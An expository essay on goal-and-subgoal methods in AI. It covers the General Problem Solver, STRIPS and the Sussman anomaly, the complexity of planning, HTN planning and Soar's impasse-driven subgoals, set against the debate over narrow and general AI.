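# Goals and subgoals in artificial intelligence: are they a narrow method or part of general intelligence?

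## What a goal-and-subgoal system is, and what its critics claim

A goal-and-subgoal system is a computer program that starts from a goal, works out which smaller goals it has to reach first, and deals with those one at a time. Programmers have written such systems since the 1950s, for tasks ranging from solving puzzles to steering robots. People explain their own actions in a similar way, as when someone filling a kettle says she wants to make tea. Researchers disagree about how much of intelligence the method can account for. Some, including people trying to build machines with broad competence, regard it as a technique for small, well-defined problems that leaves out much of what a mind does. Others reply that any general mind needs goals, even if it also needs much else.

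In this context, a goal is a state of affairs that a system both represents and acts to bring about.

### Making tea with a goal stack

Suppose a household robot has to give a guest a cup of tea. Its program has one goal, "the guest has tea", and a list of operators, which are actions described by the conditions they need and the changes they make. "Carry the cup over" needs brewed tea, and afterwards the guest has tea. "Pour" needs a teabag in the cup and boiling water, and afterwards the tea is brewed. "Switch on the kettle" needs a full kettle and produces boiling water. "Fill the kettle" and "put a teabag in the cup" need only what is already in the kitchen.

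The program compares its goal with the current state of the kitchen. The guest has no tea, so the program searches for an operator that would change this. It finds "carry the cup over", but there is no brewed tea to carry. "The tea is brewed" then becomes a subgoal, a goal that a system adopts because reaching it helps to reach another goal. The program keeps all its goals in a goal stack, a last-in, first-out list, so it works on the newest goal first and removes it when it is done.

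| Step | What the program does | Goal stack afterwards, newest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives its task | guest has tea |
| 2 | Finds that carrying the cup over needs brewed tea | tea is brewed; guest has tea |
| 3 | Finds that pouring needs a teabag in the cup | teabag is in cup; tea is brewed; guest has tea |
| 4 | Puts the teabag in and removes that subgoal | tea is brewed; guest has tea |
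| 5 | Finds that pouring also needs boiling water | water is boiling; tea is brewed; guest has tea |
| 6 | Finds that the kettle must be full | kettle is full; water is boiling; tea is brewed; guest has tea |
| 7 | Fills the kettle and removes that subgoal | water is boiling; tea is brewed; guest has tea |
| 8 | Switches on the kettle, waits, removes that subgoal | tea is brewed; guest has tea |
| 9 | Pours and removes that subgoal | guest has tea |
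| 10 | Carries the cup over and removes the last goal | empty |

At step 6 the stack is at its deepest, and every entry except the oldest serves the one below it. The kettle has to be full so that the water can boil, the water has to boil so that the tea can brew, and so on down to "The guest has tea." This is the top-level goal, meaning a goal that the system does not hold for the sake of any other goal, even though it sits at the bottom of the stack. A human host would have a further reason for making tea, but the robot has none because its owner gave it no higher goal.

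Many systems do all their planning before they act, whereas the robot in the table seems to alternate between the two. They use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading from a start state to a goal state. The planner goes through the same steps on a description of the kitchen, then outputs a plan of five actions: teabag, fill, switch on, pour, carry. It has to search because there is usually more than one way to proceed. If the kitchen also has a saucepan and a stove, two operators yield boiling water, and the planner may try one, find that the stove is broken, and go back to the other. With twelve possible actions at every step, there are 12⁵, or 248,832, different sequences of five. Working backwards from the goal eliminates most of them, because the planner considers only actions that produce something it currently needs.

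### Goals inside a system and goals as a description

An electric kettle switches itself off when the water boils. Someone watching it might say that it is trying to bring the water to the boil and no further. Inside the kettle, steam bends a strip made of two metals, which trips a switch. Nothing in the kettle represents boiling water. Saying that the kettle is "trying" still helps us predict what it will do, but it only describes the kettle's behaviour from outside.

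The robot is different because an engineer can open its memory, find the entry "the guest has tea", change it to "the guest has coffee", and, if the program has operators for coffee, watch the robot do something else. A system contains an explicit goal if part of it represents the goal and its behaviour depends on that part.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a robot has goals. A programmer could give a second robot a fixed routine of five movements and no goals, and on most days it would appear to make tea the same way as the first. The difference shows when something in the kitchen changes. If the kettle is already full, the robot with the goal stack skips filling it because that condition already holds, while the robot with the routine still goes to the tap. Even this does not prove much, since the programmer could add a check for full kettles to the routine. Behaviour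 is evidence about what a system contains, but the strength of that evidence depends on the range of cases tested.

Some broad claims about goals and intelligence are only about how a system can be described. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run in full. He observes that most, perhaps all, known facets of intelligence "can be formulated as goal driven" or, more precisely, as maximising a utility function, in a passage that Pei Wang quotes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online guide to the field. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Formal definitions of intelligence often take this form. A theorist can describe a machine this way even if it contains nothing like a goal stack. It is therefore clearest to use the word "goal" only for cases like the robot's,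 and to say only that the kettle's behaviour looks purposeful.

### Narrow and general AI

The tea robot is an example of narrow AI, a system built for one task or domain that cannot apply its skill to others. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent much of his career on general AI, believes he got the term "narrow AI" from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel (2007) gives as examples IBM's chess program Deep Blue and the Stanford car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles. Each does one thing very well but does not understand its context.

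Kurzweil called the other kind "strong AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls disliking the term, partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel expected the title to cause trouble, so he e-mailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, instead credit Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss together.

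Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had already used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious.

Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) requires a general AI to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, to be able to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and to be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. The last requirement matters most to the dispute over goals. General AI here means a system that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones its builders did not foresee.

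People who adopted the new name thought they were returning to an old project. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that think, learn and reason as people do, and according to Voss and Jovanović, he expected success within months. Wang writes that mainstream researchers turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Many of them assumed that solutions to narrow problems would add up to general intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin concede that this is true to an extent, but argue that the best way to build one mental faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind.

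Voss and Jovanović write that the field first aimed to put intelligence into the system, but that in narrow AI it came to reach particular goals through the programmer's ingenuity. Their complaint applies to the tea robot. Someone had to notice that pouring requires boiling water and write it down as a condition, so on this view much of the intelligence in the robot's tea-making belongs to the person who wrote the list.

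Researchers still disagree about what "general" means. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of its goals, and its ability to accept problems stated in a general language. In the same year, Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors proposed measuring AGI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, who signed that proposal, defends it in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* against definitions based on profits or jobs replaced. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are the wrong standard because human intelligence is not truly general either.

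Researchers disagree even about what the existing schemes imply. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" in 2023. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), their scheme puts leading language models at the first level of AGI, but according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it classifies current systems as narrow. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI declared in September 2026 that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

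### Four claims and a reply

Critics of goal-and-subgoal systems, including builders of general AI such as Richard Loosemore, make four distinct claims, often together.

1. No one has built a general system this way. The successes of the method lie in narrow domains.
2. The method breaks when goals are abstract or the world is open. A program can check whether a kettle is full, but it has no such check for whether a guest feels welcome, and a real house produces events that no list of operators covers.
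3. Much thinking is not the pursuit of goals. People daydream, notice things and follow stray associations, and a program that only works through a stack does none of this.
4. Predictions about general AI that assume a goal stack are unreliable. If general systems will not run on goal stacks, an argument about what such a system would do with its top-level goal may describe a machine that nobody will build.

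Different evidence bears on each of these claims. The claim that no one has built a general system out of goals and subgoals is historical, and one working counterexample would refute it. Without one, the claim's weight depends on how well other methods have done over the same decades. The difficulty with abstract goals concerns how the program works. "The guest feels welcome" can go into the stack as easily as "the kettle is full", but some operator must list it among its changes, and the program must be able to tell when it has happened.

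Whether thinking is mostly the pursuit of goals is a question for psychology, and the answer depends on what "goal" means. An observer can describe a daydream as serving rest or rehearsal, but it is much harder to find a stored goal that caused it. The complaint about predictions depends on the critics' other claims and on how the forecaster argued. A forecast requires the system to have a goal stack if it reasons from entries in that stack, but not if it uses goals only to describe how the system tends to behave.

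The main reply to the critics comes from the book that gave AGI its name. Goertzel and Pennachin discuss the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke goals into subgoals, and call its basic procedure "probably necessary in planning and goal satisfaction for a mind". They also blame the program's rigidity for limiting the problems it could handle, so they share some of the critics' dissatisfaction but still keep the goals. Goertzel's own description of general intelligence also relies on goals. He describes a system that can enter an unfamiliar context and work out for itself how to achieve its goals there, much as a person who moves to a new country learns the language and customs.

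Someone who accepts this reply can agree with the critics that a goal stack alone is not a mind, but still disagree with them about the place of goals among the other parts. For example, a host is halfway to the kettle when her guest begins to cry, and she goes back to sit beside him. A defender of goals can say that the guest's comfort was her goal all along, that making tea was a subgoal, and that she has now found a better one. A critic can say that she went back because she heard him and it mattered to her, not because of an entry in a stack, and that whatever made it matter also determines which goals she takes up.

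## Splitting a goal into subgoals: the General Problem Solver and its successors

Goertzel and Pennachin think a planning mind will probably need the basic procedure of the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the program in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes its design. Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create". O'Reilly's *GPS*, an extract from a programming textbook by Peter Norvig, describes the aim as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Much of the later argument about GPS concerns what a suitable description is and who has to write it.

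The same three men had already written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in propositional logic by working backwards. It applied three methods to the theorem, each using the axioms and theorems it had already proved. Sometimes a method completed the proof, but more often it produced a new proposition from which the theorem would follow. The program added this subproblem to the end of a list and took the next problem from the front, so it eventually reached every subproblem, which a goal stack does not guarantee. But it had little means of identifying promising subproblems.

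The logician Hao Wang then showed that other procedures could prove the same theorems with far less computation. They would also always find a proof if one existed, whereas the Logic Theorist could miss it. Its defenders answered that Newell and his colleagues cared less about these particular theorems than about how to attack hard problems in general, and that Wang's procedures could not build on earlier results. Both points seem fair, but a specialised method had still outperformed a supposedly general one on the examples used to demonstrate it.

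### Means-ends analysis

GPS chose its next step by means-ends analysis, the method behind the tea robot's stack: find a difference between the present state and the goal, then find an action known to reduce it. GPS worked with three types of goal:

- **Transform** one state into another. The program compares the two and, if they differ, sets up a goal to reduce the most important difference.
- **Reduce** a difference. The program looks the difference up in a table, which lists the operators that may help with it.
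- **Apply** an operator. If the present state meets the operator's conditions, the program applies it. If not, each unmet condition is a new difference to reduce.

Each type of goal can call on the others, so the program can go as many levels deep as a problem requires.

One of its early exercises was to derive "(Q or P) and S" from "S and (not-P implies Q)". The program compared the two expressions from the outside in, so it found differences around the main "and" before differences inside the brackets.

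| Present expression | First difference from the target | Rule from the table |
|---|---|---|
| S and (not-P implies Q) | S is on the wrong side of "and" | "A and B" equals "B and A" |
| (not-P implies Q) and S | "implies" where the target has "or" | "not-A implies B" equals "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and S | P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" equals "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and S | None | |

Every rule in this example can be applied as soon as the program finds it. Newell and Simon's best-known illustration shows what happens when an operator can't be applied right away. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance. His car reduces distance, but it won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one. The difference is now one of communication, which he can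 reduce by telephoning the shop.

Norvig's textbook turned the story into a small planning problem, which Håkan Kjellerstrand's *GPS School problem in Picat* reproduces in a modern programming language. At the start, the son is at home, the car battery is dead, and the father has some money and a phone book.

| Difference | Operator that reduces it | Unmet conditions, which become subgoals |
|---|---|---|
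| Son is at home, not at school | Drive son to school | Car works |
| Car does not work | Shop installs battery | Shop knows the problem; shop has the money |
| Shop does not know the problem | Tell shop the problem | Father is in contact with the shop |
| Father has no contact with the shop | Telephone shop | Father knows the number |
| Father does not know the number | Look up number | None |
| Shop does not have the money | Give shop money | None |

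The father carries out the steps in a different order from the one in which the program reasons about them. The plan is for him to look up the shop's number, call, explain the problem, pay, have the battery installed and drive to school.

GPS itself contains nothing about logic or cars. It was the first program to separate its knowledge of a problem, which it received as data, from its strategy for solving problems. This was an advance because a programmer could now get a solution to a problem without knowing how to solve it, as long as she knew what the available actions do. The separation is also the basis for calling GPS general, since moving from logic to nursery schools requires only new data.

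Simple versions of the method fail even on the school-run example. Suppose the father has two goals, to keep his money and to get his son to school. A program that takes the goals in order marks the first as done because he already has the money. It then spends the money on a battery to achieve the second, and reports success even though the first goal is no longer met. Or suppose someone adds a sensible-looking operator, "ask the shop for its number", which requires contact with the shop. Contact requires the number, and the program may try to get the number by asking, which again requires contact, so the stack of subgoals grows forever. The program can easily avoid this loop by refusing any subgoal that is already on the stack. The lost money reflects a deeper problem, which is related to why subgoals help at all.

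### Why subgoals shorten a search

Suppose a program has 10 choices at each step and needs 12 steps to reach its goal, so there are 10¹² possible sequences. If two states that the solution passes through are known, one after step 4 and another after step 8, the program can run three searches of 4 steps each. Each search covers 10⁴ sequences, for a total of 3 × 10⁴. At a million sequences a second, the single 12-step search could take eleven and a half days, while the three short ones together take about three hundredths of a second.

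With *b* choices at each step, a search of *n* steps covers *bⁿ* sequences, because the number of choices multiplies at every step. If subgoals split the search into *k* equal parts, each part covers *b*ⁿᐟᵏ sequences, and adding the parts gives a total of *k* × *b*ⁿᐟᵏ.

Subgoals shorten a search so much that a program can guess them badly many times and still search far less than it would without them. A 20-step search with 10 choices at each step covers 10²⁰ sequences, and four well-placed subgoals reduce this to 5 × 10⁴. If the program first searches that many sequences for each of a million useless sets of subgoals, it still covers only about 5 × 10¹⁰, two billion times fewer than without subgoals. This is the strongest argument for splitting goals, and it applies in any domain. Any system that solves long problems by search, whatever it is made of, needs some way to divide them.

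The calculation assumes that each subgoal is a complete state, like a town on the road to the destination. But the subgoals in GPS are usually single conditions, such as "the shop has the money". Many different states meet a single condition, and some of them are bad places to continue from.

### When one subgoal undoes another

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute wrote a planner called STRIPS, which gave the field its standard way of describing actions. A state is a set of conditions that are true, and every condition outside the set counts as false. An operator has three lists: its preconditions, the conditions it adds and the conditions it deletes. If a state *S* contains all the preconditions of an operator *o*, then applying *o* gives the new state

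(*S* − delete(*o*)) ∪ add(*o*),

which means: take away what the operator deletes, then put in what it adds. The goal is also a set of conditions, and a plan succeeds if they all hold in the state it leads to.

Gerald Sussman, then a doctoral student at MIT, used three toy blocks to show how subgoals can interfere with each other. Block C sits on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The robot can move one block at a time and needs only two operators.

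| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear | x is on the table; y is clear | x is on y |
| Stack x on y | x is on the table; x is clear; y is clear | x is on y | x is on the table; y is clear |

A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The goal splits naturally into "A is on B" and "B is on C", but the planner runs into trouble if it finishes one before starting the other.

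If the planner starts with "A is on B", it clears A by unstacking C, then stacks A on B. To achieve "B is on C", it then has to clear B by unstacking A, which undoes the first subgoal, before it can stack B on C. If it checks its goals again at the end, it will find that "A is on B" no longer holds and stack A on B again, for a total of five moves.

Starting with "B is on C" is worse. The planner stacks B on C in one move, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a pile of three blocks. To free A, the planner must take off B and then C. It then stacks A on B, but B is no longer on C, so it unstacks A, stacks B on C and stacks A on B again, for a total of seven moves.

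The best plan takes three moves: unstack C from A, stack B on C, and stack A on B. The first and last moves serve the subgoal "A is on B", and the middle one serves "B is on C". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other cannot find this plan, whichever subgoal it starts with. This problem is called the Sussman anomaly. The father who spends the money he wanted to keep has a milder form of the same problem.

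Sussman and his supervisor, Marvin Minsky, believed that intelligence requires a long list of exceptions and tricks, and Sussman built a system that drafted plans and then debugged them. Later planning programs use a more systematic method. They record which conditions each step requires, and order the steps so that none deletes a condition that another still requires. In the three-block problem, this determines the order of the whole plan. The robot can lift C off A only while C is clear, so it must do this before stacking B on C. It can move B onto C only while B is clear, so it must stack A on B last.

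The Sussman anomaly shows that a planner must keep track of how subgoals affect each other as well as split the goal into them, and a bare goal stack has nowhere to record these effects. Most modern planners can solve the anomaly, so it is not a good argument against planning today.

### How general the General Problem Solver was

George Ernst and Newell tested the program's generality directly. They published a paper on the work in 1967 and a book in 1969. Their aim was to widen the range of problems that GPS could take on, without trying to make it better at hard ones. The usual count of its tasks is eleven:

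- getting missionaries and cannibals across a river
- getting a father and his two sons across a river
- the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs between pegs
- measuring out water with two jugs
- turning over three coins
- helping a monkey to reach some bananas
- the bridges of Königsberg
- completing a series of letters
- parsing a sentence
- symbolic integration
- proving a theorem in predicate logic

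Ten of the eleven problems have solutions, and GPS solved them. The exception is Königsberg, where the task is to cross each of seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such route exists. GPS could only search for one and fail, because it had no way to reason about all possible routes at once, as Euler did.

The variety is impressive for a program of the 1960s, but Ernst and Newell had to supply a lot for each task. They described the start state and the goal, defined the operators and their conditions, and specified which differences the program should look for and which of these mattered most. They also supplied the difference table, which lists the operators relevant to each difference. Because this table directs the search, a person who fills it in well has already done some of the problem-solving.

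The form of the description also mattered. The earlier program compared its current state with one particular target, which works for the logic exercise above. Symbolic integration has no single target, because any expression without an integral sign will do, so the program needed a way to represent a whole class of acceptable results. Each such extension had to work with the program's existing procedures for comparing states and applying operators. Ernst and Newell found that this requirement conflicted with making the notation more general, because the program can do very little with a notation loose enough to express almost any problem.

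The number of possible states in the river puzzle depends on how it is described. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. If the description names all six people, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to distribute them and the boat between the banks. If it only counts the missionaries and cannibals on each bank, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. A person who chooses the second description removes three quarters of the states before the program starts.

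The same puzzle is awkward for means-ends analysis. The obvious difference to reduce is the number of people on the starting bank, but somebody has to row the boat back after each crossing, which increases that number. A program that accepted only moves that reduce it would stop after the first crossing. Allowing one person to row back each time is not enough either. After five crossings, one missionary and one cannibal are left on the starting bank, and the only safe crossing that doesn't undo the last one takes a missionary and a cannibal back, which makes four people there. To solve the puzzle, a program needs either a more subtle set of differences or the ability to accept temporary setbacks.

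The Tower of Hanoi and the river puzzle are also tiny. On larger problems the number of possible sequences grew too fast, and GPS never solved a sizable problem outside puzzles and formal systems. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, and this work led to the Soar system.

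*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticizes bad habits in AI research, including the way researchers named their programs. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes McDermott's remarks that "GPS" had come to mean "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles" and that the full name had caused a lot of needless excitement. He proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. This name is accurate because the program searches a network of states connected by operators, guided by local features, which are the differences between the current state and the goal. The river puzzle is hard for GPS because those differences can lead the search in the wrong direction.

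McDermott objects to what the name "General Problem Solver" leads people to expect. His complaint doesn't show that the method is useless, and a program that handled ten quite different tasks had some claim to the word "general". But the name blurs a distinction that Ernst and Newell make in their work, between accepting many kinds of problem and being good at solving them.

### How hard planning can be

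Computer scientists have known precisely since the 1990s how hard planning is in the worst case. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even in the simplest form of STRIPS, where every condition is a plain statement that is either true or false. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in this class. Nearly all experts believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

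Planning can be difficult because a problem with a short description may need a very long plan. Suppose a row of *n* lamps is off and the goal is to have all of them on. Each lamp has one operator, which can be used only when every lamp to the right is on. It turns its own lamp on and all the lamps to the right off. The lamps therefore work like a binary counter, and the shortest plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Twenty lamps need 1,048,575 steps. With fifty lamps, a robot that performed a million steps a second would take more than 35 years, although the full description of the problem fits on a few pages.

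The lamps take so long because each operator undoes the work of earlier ones, as in the Sussman anomaly. Bylander found that planning stays PSPACE-complete even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two effects. However, deciding whether a plan exists becomes easy if operators never delete anything and never require a condition to be false. No operator can then undo or block another, so the program can apply every operator it can until nothing new becomes true, then check whether the goal has been reached.

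Many modern planners use this easy case to guide their search in the hard one. They estimate the distance to the goal by working out roughly how many steps it would take if no operator deleted anything. For Sussman's blocks, the shortest plan without deletions has three steps, which happens to be the true number. For the lamps, the estimate is far too low because it ignores the deletions that make the problem long.

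A second family of planners starts from ready-made ways to split a goal. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a person supplies methods, which are recipes for dividing a task into smaller ones. A method for "take son to school" might consist of "make sure the car works" and "drive". The planner chooses among the methods and fits the resulting steps together. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that this makes planning harder in the general case, even though a person has already done the splitting. HTN planning is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists.

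No program can solve every hierarchical task network (HTN) problem, because a task can contain itself, so a planner may keep dividing it forever, and the steps of two such tasks can mix in any order. Erol and his colleagues showed that a program able to solve every HTN problem could also tell whether any two context-free grammars (sets of rules for building strings of symbols) have a string in common. Logicians had already proved that no program can do this in all cases. HTN planning becomes decidable if no task can contain itself, or if every method for dividing a task fixes the order of its steps.

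These theorems concern the problems themselves, so they apply to every solver, including those that don't use goals. The problem with fifty lamps would take a person, a neural network or a creature with no goals just as many steps. Worst-case hardness therefore counts against planners as models of general intelligence no more than it counts against people.

Worst cases can also be rare. Someone who knows about blocks can build any set of towers by putting every block on the table and then stacking them from the bottom up. This plan may not be the shortest, but it is always quick to find and never takes more than two moves per block. We can't infer from the general theorem how hard block problems are, and most of the planning that people care about may be more like the blocks problem than the lamps problem.

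If the experts are right about PSPACE, the theorems rule out the most ambitious kind of universal problem solver, a program that quickly solves any problem in the STRIPS notation. A planner can still accept any such problem, but to be fast it has to exploit some regularity in the problems it actually meets, and somebody or something has to find that regularity.

### Who writes the description

Planning researchers have a good reply to the charge that their programs are narrow, because the same program can solve problems in unrelated domains. *Classical planning* means planning with fully known states and predictable actions. *Classical Planning* (2010), a chapter of Stuart Russell and Norvig's textbook, presents an "expressive yet carefully constrained language" for such problems. The constraints allow a planner to exploit a problem's structure without built-in knowledge of its subject. In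 1998 a committee led by McDermott produced a common notation called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the kinds of objects and actions in a domain, and another gives a particular start state and goal. A planner that reads PDDL can schedule lifts and route parcels without any change to its code.

By this standard a planner is much more general than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The people who wrote the planner may never have thought about lifts, so the planner partly meets the requirement that a general system should handle tasks its builders did not foresee.

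*General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, says that GPS could solve problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area", and the same is true of its successors. A person has to supply this knowledge by deciding which objects exist, which facts about them matter, and what each action needs and changes. The school problem doesn't mention petrol, the shop's opening hours or whether the boy is ill, because whoever wrote it judged that these could be left out.

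The monkey and the bananas, one of the tasks that Ernst and Newell gave to GPS, shows how much this judgement can include. A monkey is in one corner of a room, a box is in another, and bananas hang from the ceiling out of reach. In the usual STRIPS version, the monkey can "climb up" only if it is at the box, and doing so puts it high up. It can "take bananas" only if it is high up and under the bananas. The plan has four steps: walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb up, and take them. A planner finds this plan at once. For a real monkey, the hard part is seeing that a box can serve as a ladder, and whoever wrote the file has already put that into the definition of "climb up".

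Even a correct description can need adjusting to suit a particular planner. A programmer who encoded the school run for another solver found that the solver only worked if telephoning the shop deleted the father's knowledge of the number, so he made the same action restore that knowledge. Nothing in the real situation requires this, so he had to understand the program's quirks as well as the domain. Voss and Jovanović have this kind of contribution in mind when they say that the intelligence in narrow AI belongs largely to the programmer.

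A defender can accept all of this and reply that writing descriptions is a separate job. If another part of a general mind turned what it saw and heard into objects, conditions and operators, the planner could work from those, and splitting a long search would save as much as ever. That seems right, and language models can now draft PDDL files from ordinary English. But the planner would then do much less of the work than Simon claimed for it in the 1950s. The other part would have to recognize that a box can be climbed on, even in a room nobody had described in advance, and means-ends analysis provides no method for doing that.

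## Finding subgoals without a programmer: impasses and learned skills

Ernst and Newell had to write a new table of differences for each task they gave GPS, and the table determined which subgoals the program would find. Two lines of research aim to remove the need for a programmer to do this. In Soar, which Newell built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, a subgoal arises whenever the program can't select its next step. The second line is in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Researchers in this line want the system to learn skills it can use as ready-made steps in a plan, and to determine for itself which skills are worth learning.

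### How Soar makes a decision, or fails to

Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning fixed machinery on which people build programs for particular tasks. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *SOAR*, trace its ancestry back through GPS to the Logic Theorist and propose it as a basis for general intelligence. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, a set of possible states with operators that lead from one state to another. All its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules, which it uses in a repeating decision cycle with two phases:

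1. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions hold fires at once and adds facts or preferences to working memory, the program's record of the current situation. These additions may trigger further rules. The phase ends when no rule has anything to add.
2. **Decision.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects a problem space, a state or an operator. A preference can mark a choice as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or rank it against another choice.

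When the preferences don't determine what to do next, Soar reaches one of four kinds of impasse. The kitchen examples here continue the tea robot case.

| Impasse | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several choices remain and nothing ranks them | Kettle or saucepan? |
| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other | One rule ranks the kettle above the saucepan, another does the reverse |
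| No-change | The cycle produces nothing new to select | The robot has selected "make tea", but no rule carries it out |
| Rejection | Rules have rejected the current choice and no other is left | The kettle and the stove are both broken |

Soar responds to any impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it. It then searches another problem space for the missing knowledge. If it reaches another impasse there, it creates another subgoal, so the subgoals form a stack. GPS mostly set up subgoals to reduce differences or to meet an operator's conditions, whereas Soar can set one up for any decision, including which operator to use and how good a resulting state is, without a programmer listing these subgoals in advance.

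Soar's stack is also less rigid than the tea robot's. Soar checks every level on each cycle, and if new information settles a decision near the top-level goal, Soar drops all the subgoals that depended on that decision.

### One impasse in the eight puzzle

The eight puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank space in a three-by-three frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank.

| | Start | Target |
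|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Middle row | 1 6 4 | 8 – 4 |
| Bottom row | 7 – 5 | 7 6 5 |

From the starting position, Soar can slide the 6 down, the 5 left or the 7 right. Suppose it has rules for making moves but none for choosing between them.

1. All three moves are acceptable and nothing ranks them. This is a tie, so Soar creates the subgoal of choosing a move.
2. To choose, it has to evaluate each candidate. It starts with the 6, but no rule gives the value of that move. This is a no-change impasse, so Soar creates a second subgoal, to work out the value.
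3. It tries the move on an internal copy of the board, and the 6 lands in its target cell. A rule written for this puzzle gives +1 to a move that puts a tile in place, −1 to a move that takes one out of place, and 0 to a move that does neither. The move scores +1, which completes the second subgoal.
4. Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Both score −1, because the 5 and the 7 are already in place.
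5. Further rules turn the scores into preferences, which break the tie. Soar slides the 6 down.

When a subgoal ends, Soar turns its result into a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find which of the facts they used were present before the subgoal began. These facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The rule learned from the second subgoal assigns +1 to a move if it would slide a tile into the blank and the blank is where that tile belongs. Soar didn't use the tile's number to reach this result, so the 6 isn't part of the rule. The rule applies to any tile anywhere on the board, and such moves will not cause the same no-change impasse again.

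### What the learned rules were worth

On one eight puzzle, Soar examined 20 states without learning and 15 with chunking turned on, because rules learned from the early moves helped with the later ones. When it repeated the puzzle, it examined 10. In a separate run to test whether the rules carried over to a new problem, Soar practised on a different eight puzzle and then examined 16 states on the first one, instead of 20.

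Newell and colleagues also rebuilt in Soar part of R1, an expert system with 3,300 rules that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. To guide the search, they could write extra rules by hand about which operator to prefer, or let Soar learn such rules. They measured how many decision cycles Soar took to complete one small order.

| Guiding rules written by hand | Without learning | While learning | Same order again |
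|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

With no guidance, Soar learned 59 rules and cut its work by 72 per cent on the first attempt. This is good evidence against the claim that a person must write everything in. However, Soar needed fewer cycles with ten rules from a person who knew the task (150) than with its own learning alone (485), and it got down to 7 cycles only when it repeated an identical order.

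A test of a fuller version on 15 different orders gives a better idea of how well the learning transfers. During the first round of learning, Soar improved by an average of 14 per cent, mostly by reusing what it had learned within the same order. Little transferred from one order to another, and some of that transfer was harmful because overly general rules misdirected the search. This version had less to gain from learning because it already contained much hand-written knowledge, and some rules tested for exact numbers that rarely recurred.

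In subtraction the learned rules were much more general. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, gave Soar nine elementary operators, such as "write the difference" and "move one column left". Soar learned one or two rules for when to use each operator, and could then solve every multi-column problem with a positive answer. But it needed a teacher to tell it which operators to try first. Its test for success checked only that each column contained an answer, so without this advice it could have learned to subtract incorrectly.

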